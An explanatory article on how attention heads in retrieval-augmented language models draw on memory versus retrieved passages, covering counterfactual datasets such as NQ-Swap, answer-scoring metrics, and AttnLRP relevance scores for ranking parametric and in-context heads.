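# Attention heads in retrieval-augmented generation: which draw on memory, which read the passage, and how their causal roles are tested

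## How a language model answers from a retrieved passage

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search system fetches documents relevant to a question, and a language model writes its answer with those documents in its prompt. The answer can come from the retrieved passage or from parametric knowledge ("memory" for short), which is what the model can answer from its trained parameters alone. The two usually agree. When they disagree, something in the network's computation determines which one the model uses. Since 2023, several groups of researchers have tried to trace this to particular attention heads, the parts of the network that carry information from one point in the text to another.

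*Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez et al., 2020) introduced the name "retrieval-augmented generation". Its system joined a retriever, which searched 21 million hundred-word chunks of Wikipedia, to a generator, a network of 400 million parameters that received the question and the retrieved text as one string. On Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, the best version matched the reference answer 44.5% of the time, compared with 36.6% for the best closed-book model in the paper, which had 11 billion parameters and answered without a passage. When none of the retrieved documents contained the right answer, the system still gave it 11.8% of the time. It can't have copied those answers, so some presumably came from the generator's parameters, though a passage can also hint at an answer without containing it.

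Lewis and colleagues trained their system to use retrieved text. Ram, Levine and colleagues (2023) showed in *In-Context Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* that this training is optional. They put the documents in front of an unchanged language model's input and still got large gains. Kahardipraja, Achtibat and colleagues (2025) use the same prompt format in *The Atlas of In-Context Learning*. When given a passage that contains the true answer, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's recall (how much of the reference answer appears in its output) rises from 51.6% to 87.7% on their main set of questions. The model receives the passage and question as one text, so any difference between reading and remembering has to arise inside its ordinary computation.

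### The boxer and the firefighter

Kahardipraja and colleagues illustrate the conflict with a false passage about Mike Tyson. It states that Tyson was a firefighter with the New York City Fire Department from 1980 to 1984, and after it comes the question "What has Mike Tyson worked as?" Closed-book, the answer is "boxer". Open-book, the model may answer "boxer" or "firefighter". (A person can have held both jobs, so the passage doesn't strictly contradict memory. The model still has to write one of them first.)

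The fact to complete is a triple $(s, r, o)$, where the subject $s$ is Mike Tyson, the relation $r$ is "has worked as", and the object $o$ is the answer. The question gives $s$ and $r$ but not $o$. The passage contains a candidate for $o$, the word "firefighter". "Boxer" does not appear in the prompt, so the network has to produce it from the name and its own parameters. Because the passage's answer is in the prompt, researchers can find the token where it starts and check which heads take information from it.

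### From text to logits

A transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, first cuts the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. These vectors then go through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update and adds it to the vector already there, so that every token position carries a running total. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this total the residual stream. A layer consists of several attention heads, which run in parallel, followed by an MLP layer, a small feed-forward network. Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, write the result of a layer as a sum of three terms. With the layer numbers left out, it is

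$$\mathbf{x}_i^{\text{after}} = \mathbf{x}_i^{\text{before}} + \mathbf{a}_i + \mathbf{m}_i$$

where $\mathbf{x}_i^{\text{before}}$ and $\mathbf{x}_i^{\text{after}}$ are the residual stream at position $i$ on either side of the layer, $\mathbf{a}_i$ is what the attention heads add and $\mathbf{m}_i$ is what the MLP layer adds.

After the last layer, the network multiplies the vector at the final position by an output matrix. This gives every token in the vocabulary a score, its logit, and a softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. The Tyson prompt ends in "A:", and the contest between passage and memory comes down to whether "boxer" or "firefighter" has the higher logit at that point. (A tokeniser may split either word into pieces; treating each as a single token does no harm for now.)

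MLP layers process each position separately, and only attention heads move information between positions. An answer copied from the passage, such as "firefighter", therefore depends on one head, or several in successive layers, carrying information about that word to the end of the prompt. The heads' role is less clear when the model recalls "boxer" from memory, because MLP layers hold a good deal of factual knowledge. According to *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023), MLP layers add the subject's attributes to its vector, and attention then extracts the one needed to answer the question. Studying only the heads covers only part of the recall process, and Kahardipraja and colleagues name the interplay between heads and MLP layers as an open question in their own work.

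### What one head computes

At position $i$, head $h$ assigns an attention weight $A_{i,j}^h$ to each position $j$ up to and including $i$. It gets these weights by comparing a vector computed at $i$ (the query) with one computed at each $j$ (the key) and passing the results through a softmax, so they are positive and sum to 1. The head also multiplies the residual stream at each $j$ by a trained matrix $W_V^h$, which gives a value vector. The head output is the weighted sum of the value vectors:

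$$\mathbf{z}_i^h = \sum_{j} A_{i,j}^h \, W_V^h \, \mathbf{x}_j$$

Suppose a head at the end of the Tyson prompt puts a weight of 0.8 on "firefighter" and spreads the other 0.2 over everything else. Its output is then mostly the value vector from "firefighter", unless that vector is very short. But by the middle layers, the residual stream at "firefighter" already contains information from other tokens, so a researcher can use a high attention weight to identify which position the head reads from, but not what information it takes from there.

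The head output is small, often 64 or 128 numbers. A second trained matrix, the output projection $W_O^h$, expands it to the full width of the residual stream, and the layer adds up the results from its $H$ heads:

$$\mathbf{a}_i = \sum_{h=1}^{H} W_O^h \, \mathbf{z}_i^h$$

Standard code hides this sum, because it stacks all the head outputs into one long vector and multiplies that by one large matrix. Elhage and colleagues point out that cutting the large matrix into blocks, one per head, gives the same result. With two heads:

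$$\begin{bmatrix} W_O^1 & W_O^2 \end{bmatrix} \begin{bmatrix} \mathbf{z}^1 \\ \mathbf{z}^2 \end{bmatrix} = W_O^1 \mathbf{z}^1 + W_O^2 \mathbf{z}^2$$

The final residual stream is the input token's original vector plus everything that the heads and MLP layers added to it. Leaving aside a normalisation step, the logit of a token $t$ is the dot product of this sum with the token's vector $\mathbf{u}_t$ from the output matrix, so each head $h$ adds its own term, $\mathbf{u}_t \cdot W_O^h \mathbf{z}^h$, to the logit. *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models* (Yu, Merullo and Pavlick, 2023) computes this term for all 384 heads of Pythia-1.4b, on prompts stating, for instance, that the capital of Poland is London. Subtracting a head's term for "Warsaw" from its term for "London" gives how much the head directly raises the logit of the passage's answer relative to that of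 "Warsaw".

Several heads often each contribute part of the score that makes an answer win. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) describes heads that attend to the subject and raise the scores of many of its attributes, whether or not the question asks for them, and heads that attend to the relation and raise the scores of many answers of the right type. For a question about Tyson's occupation, the first group would favour words related to Tyson and the second would favour occupations, so both would raise the score of "boxer".

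Single heads are worth studying because each one adds an identifiable piece to the residual stream, which a researcher can score, delete or move to another prompt. However, the effects of these pieces do not necessarily add up. The normalisation step rescales the total by an amount that depends on the total, so changing one piece slightly changes the weight of the others. More importantly, later layers take the residual stream as input, so a head in an early layer may add almost nothing directly to the logit of "firefighter" and still matter a great deal because a later head depends on its output. Deleting two heads together can therefore do much more damage, or less, than the separate deletions would suggest.

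### Sorting heads by source

The idea that particular heads have particular jobs goes back to induction heads, which Elhage and colleagues found in two-layer networks without MLP layers. When A has been followed by B earlier in a text and A appears again, an induction head raises the probability of B. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, tested for this on repeated sequences of random tokens, which a model cannot predict from memorised text. Work on factual recall in 2022 and 2023 focused on memory, and described facts as stored largely in MLP layers and extracted by heads. In 2023, Yu and colleagues studied conflicts between memory and context, and distinguished "memory heads" from "in-context heads". Jin and colleagues described memory heads and context heads in 2024. Both groups worked mostly with one-line false statements about capital cities.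 Kahardipraja and colleagues extended this work to longer passages, open-domain questions and three instruction-tuned models of 7 to 9 billion parameters.

Kahardipraja and colleagues call a head parametric if it contributes more to correct closed-book answers than to answers taken from a passage, and in-context if the reverse is true. A parametric head would be expected to help produce "boxer" when the prompt holds only the question, and an in-context head to help produce "firefighter" when that answer comes from the passage. A head of either kind can contribute in both settings. They rank the 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by the difference between the two contributions and take 100 from each end. Any ranking would yield two such lists, so the lists are not evidence that the network divides the work this way. That evidence has to come from interfering with the listed heads and observing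 the effect.

The other two terms, "task head" and "retrieval head", describe which tokens a head's contribution mainly comes from. For a task head, these are the tokens of the question, here "What has Mike Tyson worked as?" For a retrieval head, they are the answer's tokens in the passage, here "firefighter", which the head helps copy. Most heads in both groups also rank high as in-context heads, but in Mistral and Gemma, the other two models, some task heads fall on the parametric side of the ranking. This makes sense because a model also has to interpret a closed-book question. The term "retrieval head" comes from an earlier paper, *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality* (2024), which uses it for a head that copies information from the input to the output and identifies such heads by attention weights alone.

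The hypothesis under test, which Kahardipraja and colleagues state on their conference slides, is that different heads process the information in the prompt and the model's relational knowledge. In its strong form, each group of heads contributes most in its own setting and very little in the other. In a weaker form, the same heads are active in both settings, but the balance between them shifts. If a head's role depends on the prompt, that would undermine both forms. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) cites work by Li and colleagues (2025) in which memory heads and context heads switched roles after a slight change in the degree of conflict. If that holds widely, "parametric head" describes a head's role on a certain set of prompts, not a fixed property of the head.

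### Correlated, necessary, sufficient

Suppose a study reports that a head is "responsible" for the answer "firefighter". That could mean that the head's activity goes along with the answer (correlation), that the answer fails without the head (necessity), or that the head's output can bring the answer about (sufficiency). To test for correlation, a researcher only needs to record attention weights or contributions while the model runs. To test necessity, the researcher switches the head off on a prompt where the model answers "firefighter" and checks whether the answer changes. To test sufficiency, the researcher puts the head's output into a run that would otherwise produce a different answer and checks whether the model now answers "firefighter".

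In the additive picture, whether a head is necessary or sufficient can depend on the logit of the competing answer, even when the head's own contribution stays the same. Suppose two heads each add 3 to the logit of "firefighter", which otherwise stands at 0, while "boxer" stands at 2. With either head switched off, "firefighter" still wins 3 to 2, so each head is sufficient and neither is necessary. If "boxer" instead stands at 5, "firefighter" wins 6 to 5 with both heads on but loses 3 to 5 with either one off, so each head is necessary and neither is sufficient. A score based on the heads' contributions would be the same in both cases, because each head still adds 3.

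A related problem arises when heads depend on one another. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) illustrates it with the phrase "Nobel Peace". An attention head carries "Nobel" forward, and a neuron in the next layer needs both that and "Peace". Corrupting the output of either the head or the neuron breaks the behaviour, so both are necessary. But if the whole prompt starts out corrupted, restoring the neuron's output brings the behaviour back, while restoring only the head's does not. A researcher who ran only the restoring test would therefore miss the head.

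Much of the published evidence is of the weaker kinds, and careful authors say so. Olsson and colleagues argue that induction heads account for most in-context learning, which they measure as the improvement in a model's predictions as its context grows. They call their evidence strong and causal for small models without MLP layers, but "medium" and correlational for large models.

Another common overstatement is to treat a successful intervention as a complete explanation. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) describes how researchers replace the activations of some set of components, see the output change, and then present that set as *the* mechanism. The experiment establishes only that the replacement is sufficient to shift the output on average. Raising the probability of "firefighter" from 5% to 15% would meet that standard, though it falls well short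 of producing the answer. To claim that the heads are necessary is to claim that the answer to a particular prompt would have been different without them, which requires stating what stays fixed while the heads are off. *How to use and interpret activation patching* recommends testing in both directions, which brings the evidence closer to a complete explanation, but a different set of heads might still have worked equally well.

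## Choosing questions and passages that separate memory from reading

Suppose a model receives the question "Who did US fight in world war 1?" with a passage that names Germany, and it answers "Germany". It may have copied the word from the passage or recalled it from memory. Heads that copy and heads that recall would both raise the logit of "Germany", so researchers can't identify the source from the correct answer alone. This ambiguity affects a large part of any ordinary test set, because a model can answer many of the questions closed-book.

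Researchers use two kinds of prompt to separate memory from reading. A closed-book question comes with no passage, so a correct answer has to come from the model's parameters, apart from lucky guesses and hints in the wording. A counterfactual passage contradicts what the model remembers. In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) replaced "Germany" with "Taiwan" in the passage about the war. If the model answers "Taiwan", it almost certainly used the passage, and if it still answers "Germany", it used memory.

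### Swapping the answer in a real passage

Longpre and colleagues automated the swap. Their software finds questions whose answer is a named entity (a person, date, number, organisation or location) and replaces that answer throughout the passage with another of the same type from the dataset. NQ-Swap, the main dataset Kahardipraja and colleagues use, applies this kind of swap to Natural Questions.

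Passages stay more fluent when the replacement answer has the same type as the original. Human graders found 84% of same-type replacements fluent, compared with 98% of original passages. Only 16% were fluent when the software changed the type, for example by having the United Nations guard the gates of heaven in place of Saint Peter. The graders also marked the span that answered the question, and chose the expected one in 82% of same-type swaps and 91% of originals. These percentages rest on only 80 to 100 examples each, but they suggest that swapping spoils some items, so a model can miss the planted answer on those items without having fallen back on memory.

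To measure how often a model does fall back on memory, Longpre and colleagues defined a memorization ratio, which leaves out every answer that matches neither source:

$$M_R = \frac{p_o}{p_o + p_s}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of altered examples that the model answers with the original entity, and $p_s$ is the share that it answers with the substitute. The ratio ignores all other answers, so a model that gives the original answer 20% of the time, the substitute 50% and something else 30% has the same ratio, 29%, as one that gives 20 original answers for every 50 substitutes and never answers with anything else. This was a problem in their experiments, where the conflict often pushed models into a third, usually wrong, answer. They also counted only questions that the model had answered correctly with the unaltered passage, which confirms that it could answer with the passage but not that it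 could have answered without one.

*Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts* tested models fine-tuned with a single retrieved passage per question. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) reports ratios below 3.6% on Natural Questions and 8.5% on TriviaQA for a model trained with several passages per question. Models relied more on memory when the retrieved passages contained the answer less often. A model's ratio therefore partly reflects how useful passages were during its training.

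### Four kinds of prompt

Kahardipraja and colleagues use 4,746 examples from NQ-Swap and 7,785 from TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions with answers collected from the web. They ask the questions closed-book, with a passage that contains the true answer, and with a retrieved passage that may not contain it. For NQ-Swap they also use the counterfactual passage. The retrieved passage is the best match that Dense Passage Retriever, a search system that compares vectors, finds in a copy of Wikipedia from December 2018.

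Scoring the replies takes some care, because instruction-tuned models tend to answer in whole sentences. *Evaluating Correctness and Faithfulness of Instruction-Following Models for Question Answering* (2023) gives the example "Where are One Direction from?", with "London, England" as the reference answer. GPT-3.5's reply contains the sentence "One Direction are from London, England" and also mentions Mullingar, a town that does not appear in the supplied passage. Four metrics treat this reply differently:

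- Exact match requires the reply to equal the reference, so the score is 0.
- Recall is the share of the reference's words that occur in the reply. Both words do, so the score is 1.
- BERT matching passes the question, the reference and the reply to a trained classifier, which predicts whether the two answers are equivalent. It can accept a paraphrase that shares no words with the reference, but it can also misjudge.
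- K-Precision ignores the reference and measures the share of the reply's words that occur in the passage. If "Mullingar" were the only missing word in a reply of eight words, the score would be 7/8.

Human annotators judged 961 of 1,200 such replies correct, but exact match accepted only 22% of those 961. Recall averaged 0.85 on the correct replies and 0.23 on the incorrect ones. This is a good reason to prefer recall, as Kahardipraja and colleagues do, but recall can fail to show which source a reply used. "Tyson was a boxer and then a firefighter" scores 1 against both "boxer" and "firefighter". So does a reply that mentions the passage's answer only to reject it. A limit of 20 generated tokens leaves less room for such replies but does not rule them out.

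These are Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's baselines on NQ-Swap, in percent, before any interference with its heads. For the counterfactual passages, the planted answer counts as correct.

| Prompt | Recall | Exact match | BERT matching | K-Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True passage | 87.67 | 63.63 | 90.75 | 93.62 |
| Counterfactual passage | 68.73 | 51.56 | 70.27 | 88.61 |
| Retrieved passage | 46.57 | 34.68 | 52.97 | 84.08 |
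| Closed-book | 51.64 | 32.34 | 59.52 | – |

Recall is 19 points lower with the counterfactual passage than with the true one. Competition from memory probably explains part of this gap, and spoiled passages may explain some of it too. The true passage also has an advantage because the model can answer from memory when reading fails.

On NQ-Swap, Llama does worse with a retrieved passage than with no passage, while Mistral and Gemma do slightly better. On TriviaQA, all three models that Kahardipraja and colleagues tested do worse with a retrieved passage. Llama's K-Precision of 84.08 means that most words in its replies also occur in the retrieved passage. The most likely explanation for its lower score is that it often follows a passage that lacks the answer, even when it would have answered correctly from memory.

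### What the filters leave out

To find parametric heads, Kahardipraja and colleagues keep only the closed-book questions that the model answers correctly. Without this filter, they would score heads for contributing to an answer the model did not give. But with closed-book recall near 52%, the filter discards a large part of NQ-Swap, and presumably the harder part. The heads they find are therefore ones that help with facts the model recalls well. Other heads might be involved when it half-remembers a fact or makes one up. The filter also keeps different questions for each model, so a difference between two models' parametric heads could partly come from the questions.

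When they remove heads and test the model on prompts with retrieved passages, they also keep only the replies that had a K-Precision of exactly 1 before the removal, because retrieval is imperfect and they want cases in which the model could make full use of the passage. The results therefore apply to retrieval that worked, and are weak evidence about prompts where the passage was irrelevant or the model mixed it with memory. A score of 1 also doesn't guarantee that the model copied from the passage. If "Germany" is in both the passage and the model's memory, the reply scores 1 whichever source the model used. A wrong name copied from the passage scores 1 as well. Of the open-book prompts, only the counterfactual ones are designed to separate the two sources.

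### Biographies with known facts

For more controlled experiments, Kahardipraja and colleagues built a set of 4,255 short biographies. They started with 100,000 random people from Wikidata with a recorded date of birth, place of birth, education and occupation. They kept people with notable works, because the models were likely to have memorized facts about them, and dropped anyone with incomplete labels. They then put each person's four facts in random order and used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to turn them into a text of about 150 words that included every fact verbatim.

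The text about each person in this set contains the answers to the same four questions, though their positions vary. The rest of the text is less controlled. The biography of the computer scientist Vladimir Vapnik mentions his work on support vector machines, which is not among the four facts, so Llama, which is also one of the models under test, must have added it from memory.

The facts in the biographies are true and the people are well known, so a model could give Vapnik's birthplace correctly from either the passage or memory, as it could with "Germany". The biographies are more useful for experiments that move a head's output from a prompt about one person into a prompt about another. If the first person's occupation then appears in an answer about the second, neither the passage nor ordinary recall explains it.

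### One-line statements and natural passages

Yu and colleagues used a much simpler one-line template, which Jin and colleagues adopted. It consists of a false statement about a country's capital followed by a question about that capital. Jin and colleagues wanted to keep reasoning ability from influencing the results, and they used only questions that the model answered correctly from memory. The template fixes the relation, the wording, and the position of the false answer, so prompts differ only in the country and the city. This makes a head's behaviour easy to compare across prompts.

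The drawback is that the prompt contains only one city, so a head that copies any city name would look exactly like a head that finds the answer to the question. A passage from NQ-Swap may contain several people or dates, from which the model has to select the right one, and many answers are longer than one word. But natural passages differ in length and in how often they repeat the answer, and swapping the answer leaves details that fit only the original. The altered passage about the First World War still dates the declaration of war to April 6, 1917, which fits Germany and not Taiwan. As a compromise, Jin and colleagues had GPT-3.5 rewrite their one-line statements as short documents, which makes the prose more natural but keeps the question simple.

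*Memory vs. Context?* measures how much such choices matter. It runs the capital-city template on 31 models of up to 32 billion parameters, with 47,299 prompts covering 218 countries, and adds five other relations, such as books and their authors, from an existing benchmark called ParaConflict. A test set that compares memory with reading would have to hold the following factors fixed, or vary them on purpose:

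- Whether the model knows the fact. GPT-2 and the Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters could not name a single book's author when asked without a conflict. Their failure to give the remembered author under conflict is therefore no evidence that they prefer the passage.
- The wording of the question. Qwen3-14B gave the remembered capital in 0% of cases in the question-and-answer format and in 95% when the prompt ended with "Of course, the capital of {country} is". (The paper's abstract puts the largest effect of phrasing at 80 points, its results section at 95.)
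- The relation. Averaged over all models, the remembered answer won 7% of the time for company headquarters and 58% for official languages.
- How common the name is. Pythia-12B gave the remembered capital for 11% of prompts about the rarest tenth of countries and 75% for the most common tenth. In Qwen3-32B the difference all but disappeared.
- The model's size and training. Larger models tended to use memory more, with a rank correlation of 0.53. Training after the initial pretraining had no consistent direction: it raised memory use by 21 points on average in the Instruct versions of Ministral-3 and lowered it by 13 in Qwen3.
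- The form of the false claim. Replacing the single sentence with a coherent passage of about 120 tokens increased use of the context in every model, by between 1 and 57 points.
- Other text in the prompt. With 128 tokens about plant cells between the false statement and the question, Pythia-2.8B's use of the context went from 29% to 93%. The same filler lowered it by 39 points in one Ministral model. True statements about other countries' capitals lowered it in nearly all Pythia models.
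- Position. When the plant-cell text came first and the false statement stood directly before the question, Pythia-2.8B chose the context in only 41% of cases.
- Repetition. Stating the false capital twice was enough to bring every Pythia model to between 85% and 97% use of the context.
- Negation. When the statement became "is not London", Pythia-12B's choice of the named city fell from 51% to 9%. In the smallest Pythia model it stayed at about 96%, so that model was apparently copying the city without regard to what the sentence claimed about it.

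How answers are counted also matters. *Memory vs. Context?* uses two methods, searching the generated text for either city and comparing the probabilities of the two cities. The two methods' estimates of memory use have a correlation of 0.98, but their estimates of context use have a correlation of only 0.73, mainly because a model can write a third answer, which the probability comparison cannot record.

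NQ-Swap reduces some of these risks because its questions were written by many people, so no single phrasing decides the result, and its answers cover several types. But Kahardipraja and colleagues put all the questions into one prompt format, and their open-book prompts are much longer than their closed-book prompts, as well as having a different source for the answer. A head that responds to any long passage could therefore look like one that takes the answer from the passage. Putting an irrelevant passage before the closed-book question would equalise the length, although the plant-cell results suggest that even irrelevant text can shift a model towards or away from memory.

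## Scoring heads by their contribution to the answer

Prompts that separate memory from reading let a researcher measure how much each head contributes in either case. The direct term $\mathbf{u}_t \cdot W_O^h \mathbf{z}^h$ is one possible measure, but it misses a head that helps make "firefighter" the answer by supplying information to a later head. Kahardipraja and colleagues instead use relevance, a score propagated backwards from the answer's logit through every layer, which also captures heads that act indirectly.

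The underlying method, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), began as a way to find the pixels behind an image classifier's decision. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) adapted it to transformers to score attention heads, and passed relevance back only as far as the layer under study. Early transformer versions left out the MLP blocks, according to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025). Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, worked out rules for all the main operations in a transformer, and Kahardipraja and colleagues apply these rules to their three models. (Reduan Achtibat is a lead author of both papers.)

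### From the logit back to the heads

Suppose the logit of "firefighter" at the end of the Tyson prompt is 10. LRP gives that logit a relevance of 10 and ignores the logits of all other tokens. It then divides the 10 among the numbers that produced the logit, divides each share among the numbers one step further back, and so on back to the start of the network. Ideally, the shares at every layer add up to 10. This property, which Achtibat and colleagues call conservation, puts the relevance of any component on the same scale as the logit.

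How LRP divides the relevance depends on the operation. Where the network adds numbers up or multiplies them by trained weights, each input receives a share in proportion to its contribution to the sum:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{w_{ji}\,x_i}{y_j + \varepsilon}\; R_j$$

Here $x_i$ is an input, $w_{ji}$ is the weight that connects it to output $y_j$, and $R_j$ is the relevance already assigned to that output. The tiny constant $\varepsilon$ prevents division by zero. For example, one number in the residual stream might equal 10 after a layer, with 6 from before the layer, 5 from the heads and −1 from the MLP layer. If its relevance is 4, the three parts receive 2.4, 2 and −0.4. A negative share means that the part counted against the answer.

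The activation function inside an MLP layer takes one number and returns one number, so all the relevance passes to that input. Normalisation is harder because it divides a whole vector by a measure of its size. A linear approximation at the actual input would assign about 99% of the relevance to a constant term, where it would be lost. AttnLRP therefore treats the divisor as fixed and passes the relevance through unchanged.

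Attention multiplies two things that both depend on the prompt, the attention weights and the value vectors. AttnLRP first divides the relevance of a head output among the source tokens, in proportion to what each contributed, and then gives half of each token's share to its attention weight and half to its value vector. The weight's half continues through the softmax to the raw attention scores. If $s_j$ is the raw score for token $j$ and $A_j$ is the resulting weight, the rule is

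$$R(s_j) = s_j \Big( R(A_j) - A_j \sum_k R(A_k) \Big)$$

With two tokens and raw scores of 1.39 and 0, the weights are 0.8 and 0.2. If the first weight has a relevance of 1 and the second has none, the first raw score receives 1.39 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.28 and the second receives nothing. The other 0.72 goes to a constant term and is dropped, so relevance isn't conserved at this step. Achtibat and colleagues defend the constant term by pointing out that a softmax gives every token an equal weight even when all the scores are zero.

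The same rule passes little relevance back through the attention weights of heads that attend very sharply. With a raw score of 4.6 against 0, the weight is 0.99 and only about 0.05 of the relevance gets through. The earlier heads that determined where this head attends then receive very little credit through that route, although without them it might have attended to a different word.

This procedure also assigns relevance to every intermediate number, including the head outputs. Along the direct path from a head to the logit, the shares multiply to give $\mathbf{u}_t \cdot W_O^h \mathbf{z}^h$, up to the scaling by the last normalisation step. A head's relevance is this direct term plus the relevance that reaches it through later heads and MLP layers.

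### Why not remove each head, or use the plain gradient?

*Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026), which applies AttnLRP to forecasting models, writes the whole calculation as the input times a modified gradient:

$$R(\mathbf{x}) = \mathbf{x} \odot \widetilde{\nabla}_{\mathbf{x}}\, y$$

where $y$ is the logit, $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry, and the tilde indicates that the rules above replace the ordinary derivatives at the non-linear steps. Standard software can compute this in one backward pass, which yields the relevance of all heads at once. Removing heads one at a time would take 1,024 runs of Llama for every prompt, or nearly 4.9 million runs for the 4,746 questions in NQ-Swap, and that is before testing any heads in combination. AttnLRP needs two forward passes and one backward pass per prompt, even in a version that saves memory by recomputing intermediate values.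 Kahardipraja and colleagues report about eight hours for computing their scores.

An ordinary gradient takes just as little compute to calculate, but it measures the effect of a tiny change. In a deep network, it can differ greatly between two nearly identical inputs, a problem known as gradient shattering. Normalisation adds a more systematic error, because doubling the vector that enters a normalisation step barely changes the output. The vector's entries, each multiplied by its gradient, therefore add up to roughly zero, however much the vector matters. Achtibat and colleagues saw shattering mainly in image models and write that language models "lack visible noise", so normalisation may be the bigger problem for Llama.

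The AttnLRP paper compares methods by removing input tokens in order of relevance, once starting with the most relevant and once with the least, and measuring the difference in the model's confidence between the two cases. On next-word prediction with Llama-2-7B, AttnLRP scored 10.93, the input times the plain gradient scored 0.18, and a random order scored −0.07. In question answering with Mixtral 8x7B, a larger model, the most relevant token was in the annotated answer 96% of the time for AttnLRP and 56% for the plain gradient. These differences are large, but both tests ranked input tokens, and a method that ranks tokens well could still rank heads badly.

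Achtibat and colleagues give a few examples for components inside the network. In one, a small model completed the prompt "The ice bear lives in the" with "Arctic", and AttnLRP picked out a neuron in an MLP layer that responded to text about cold. Switching off this neuron and strongly amplifying another associated with sweets changed the completion to "sweet, sugary treats of the candy store". The amplification alone could have caused this change, so the example provides little evidence about how important the cold neuron was.

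*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) objects to AttnLRP's rules for attention, starting with the example 2 × 3 × 4 = 24. If a program computes (2 × 3) × 4, splitting the relevance in half at each multiplication gives the three numbers 6, 6 and 12. If it computes 2 × (3 × 4), they get 12, 6 and 6. (Achtibat and colleagues' general rule would give them 8 each if the calculation were treated as one three-way product.) Setting any one of the numbers to zero makes the product zero, so a removal test scores all three equally. The relevance scores from two small networks that computed the same function with different groupings had a correlation of only 0.79. All heads in one model go through the same code, so the grouping can't arbitrarily favour one head over another, but the sizes of the scores do depend on a convention.

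You et al. also tested the softmax rule by comparing relevance with the effect of removing each token from the input of BERT, an older language model. On short film reviews, AttnLRP's relevance had a correlation of 0.22 with the removal effects. An earlier variant, CP-LRP, which treats the attention weights as constants and sends all relevance to the value vectors, reached 0.52. Most of the improvement came from the middle and later layers. On longer reviews the two variants were nearly equal, at 0.25 and 0.26. Achtibat et al. used a different measure on Llama-2-7B, and there AttnLRP scored higher than CP-LRP, 10.93 to 7.85. Because the models and the measures both differ, these results don't show which variant is better overall.

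The dispute matters more for heads near the start of the network. Relevance may pass through dozens of attention steps before it reaches them, and each step applies the disputed rules again. It reaches heads in the last layers after few attention steps or none.

### The difference score

To get one number per head, Kahardipraja and colleagues set all negative relevance in the head output to zero and add up the rest:

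$$\mathcal{R}^h(y) = \sum_i \sum_k \max\big( R(z^h_{i,k} \mid y),\; 0 \big)$$

The sums run over all token positions $i$ and over all the numbers $k$ in the head output, and $y$ is the answer from whose logit the relevance started. They then average this score over two sets of prompts and subtract:

$$\mathcal{D}^h = \operatorname{mean}_{\text{open-book}} \mathcal{R}^h(y_{\text{cf}}) \; - \; \operatorname{mean}_{\text{closed-book}} \mathcal{R}^h(y_{\text{true}})$$

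The relevance starts from the passage's answer $y_{\text{cf}}$, such as "firefighter", on the open-book prompts, which contain a counterfactual passage, and from the true answer $y_{\text{true}}$, such as "boxer", on the closed-book prompts. The top 100 heads in this ranking are classed as in-context and the bottom 100 as parametric. Together they make up about 20% of the 1,024 heads in Llama or Mistral and 30% of the 672 in Gemma.

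The four heads below and their scores are invented. The last column gives the difference between each head's scores after each score is divided by its column's total.

| Invented head | Open-book score | Closed-book score | Difference score | Difference in shares |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Head 1 | 9 | 1 | +8 | +0.38 |
| Head 2 | 1 | 6 | −5 | −0.32 |
| Head 3 | 10 | 9 | +1 | −0.07 |
| Head 4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | +0.2 | +0.01 |

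If we take one head from each end of the ranking, head 1 is labelled in-context and head 2 parametric, which seems right. If we take two from each end, head 3 is also labelled in-context, though it contributes almost as much to "boxer" as to "firefighter". Head 4 is also labelled parametric, even though its difference is positive and it contributes almost nothing to either answer.

The last column matters because the open-book prompts are much longer. The head score sums positive relevance over all token positions without dividing by their number, so small positive values can add up over a long passage. Relevance also grows with the logit it starts from. If the model produces higher logits for copied answers than for remembered ones, all heads will tend to get higher open-book scores, whatever they do. Converting the scores to shares removes these overall differences. In the example, this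 moves head 3 from the in-context end to the parametric end, while heads 1 and 2 keep their labels. In a real model, I would also expect the heads that contribute a lot in both settings to be most at risk of a wrong label.

### Task heads and retrieval heads

A high difference score does not indicate which part of the prompt a head uses. Kahardipraja and colleagues therefore compute another score from the relevance of the attention weights, with negative values again set to zero. For each source token $j$, they add up the relevance of all the weights with which head $h$ attends to it:

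$$\rho^h_j = \sum_i \max\big( R(A^h_{i,j} \mid y_{\text{cf}}),\; 0 \big)$$

A head's task score is the sum of $\rho^h_j$ over the question's tokens, and its retrieval score is the sum over the answer's tokens in the passage. Both scores use only the NQ-Swap prompts with counterfactual passages. The task heads are the 40 heads in each model with the highest task scores. The retrieval heads are those with the highest retrieval scores, 40 each in Llama and Mistral and 30 in Gemma.

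An attention weight differs from its relevance. Many heads put most of their attention on the first token of the prompt when there is nothing useful to attend to, a pattern known as an attention sink. Under the product rule, a weight gets relevance only to the extent that its value vector contributed to the head output and the head output contributed to the answer. A weight of 0.9 on the first token can therefore have almost no relevance, while a weight of 0.1 on "firefighter" has a lot.

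CP-LRP assigns no relevance to attention weights, so a researcher using it would have to sum the relevance of the value vectors instead. Under AttnLRP, the two sums would be equal before negative relevance scores are dropped, because AttnLRP splits the relevance of each product of a weight and a value equally between them.

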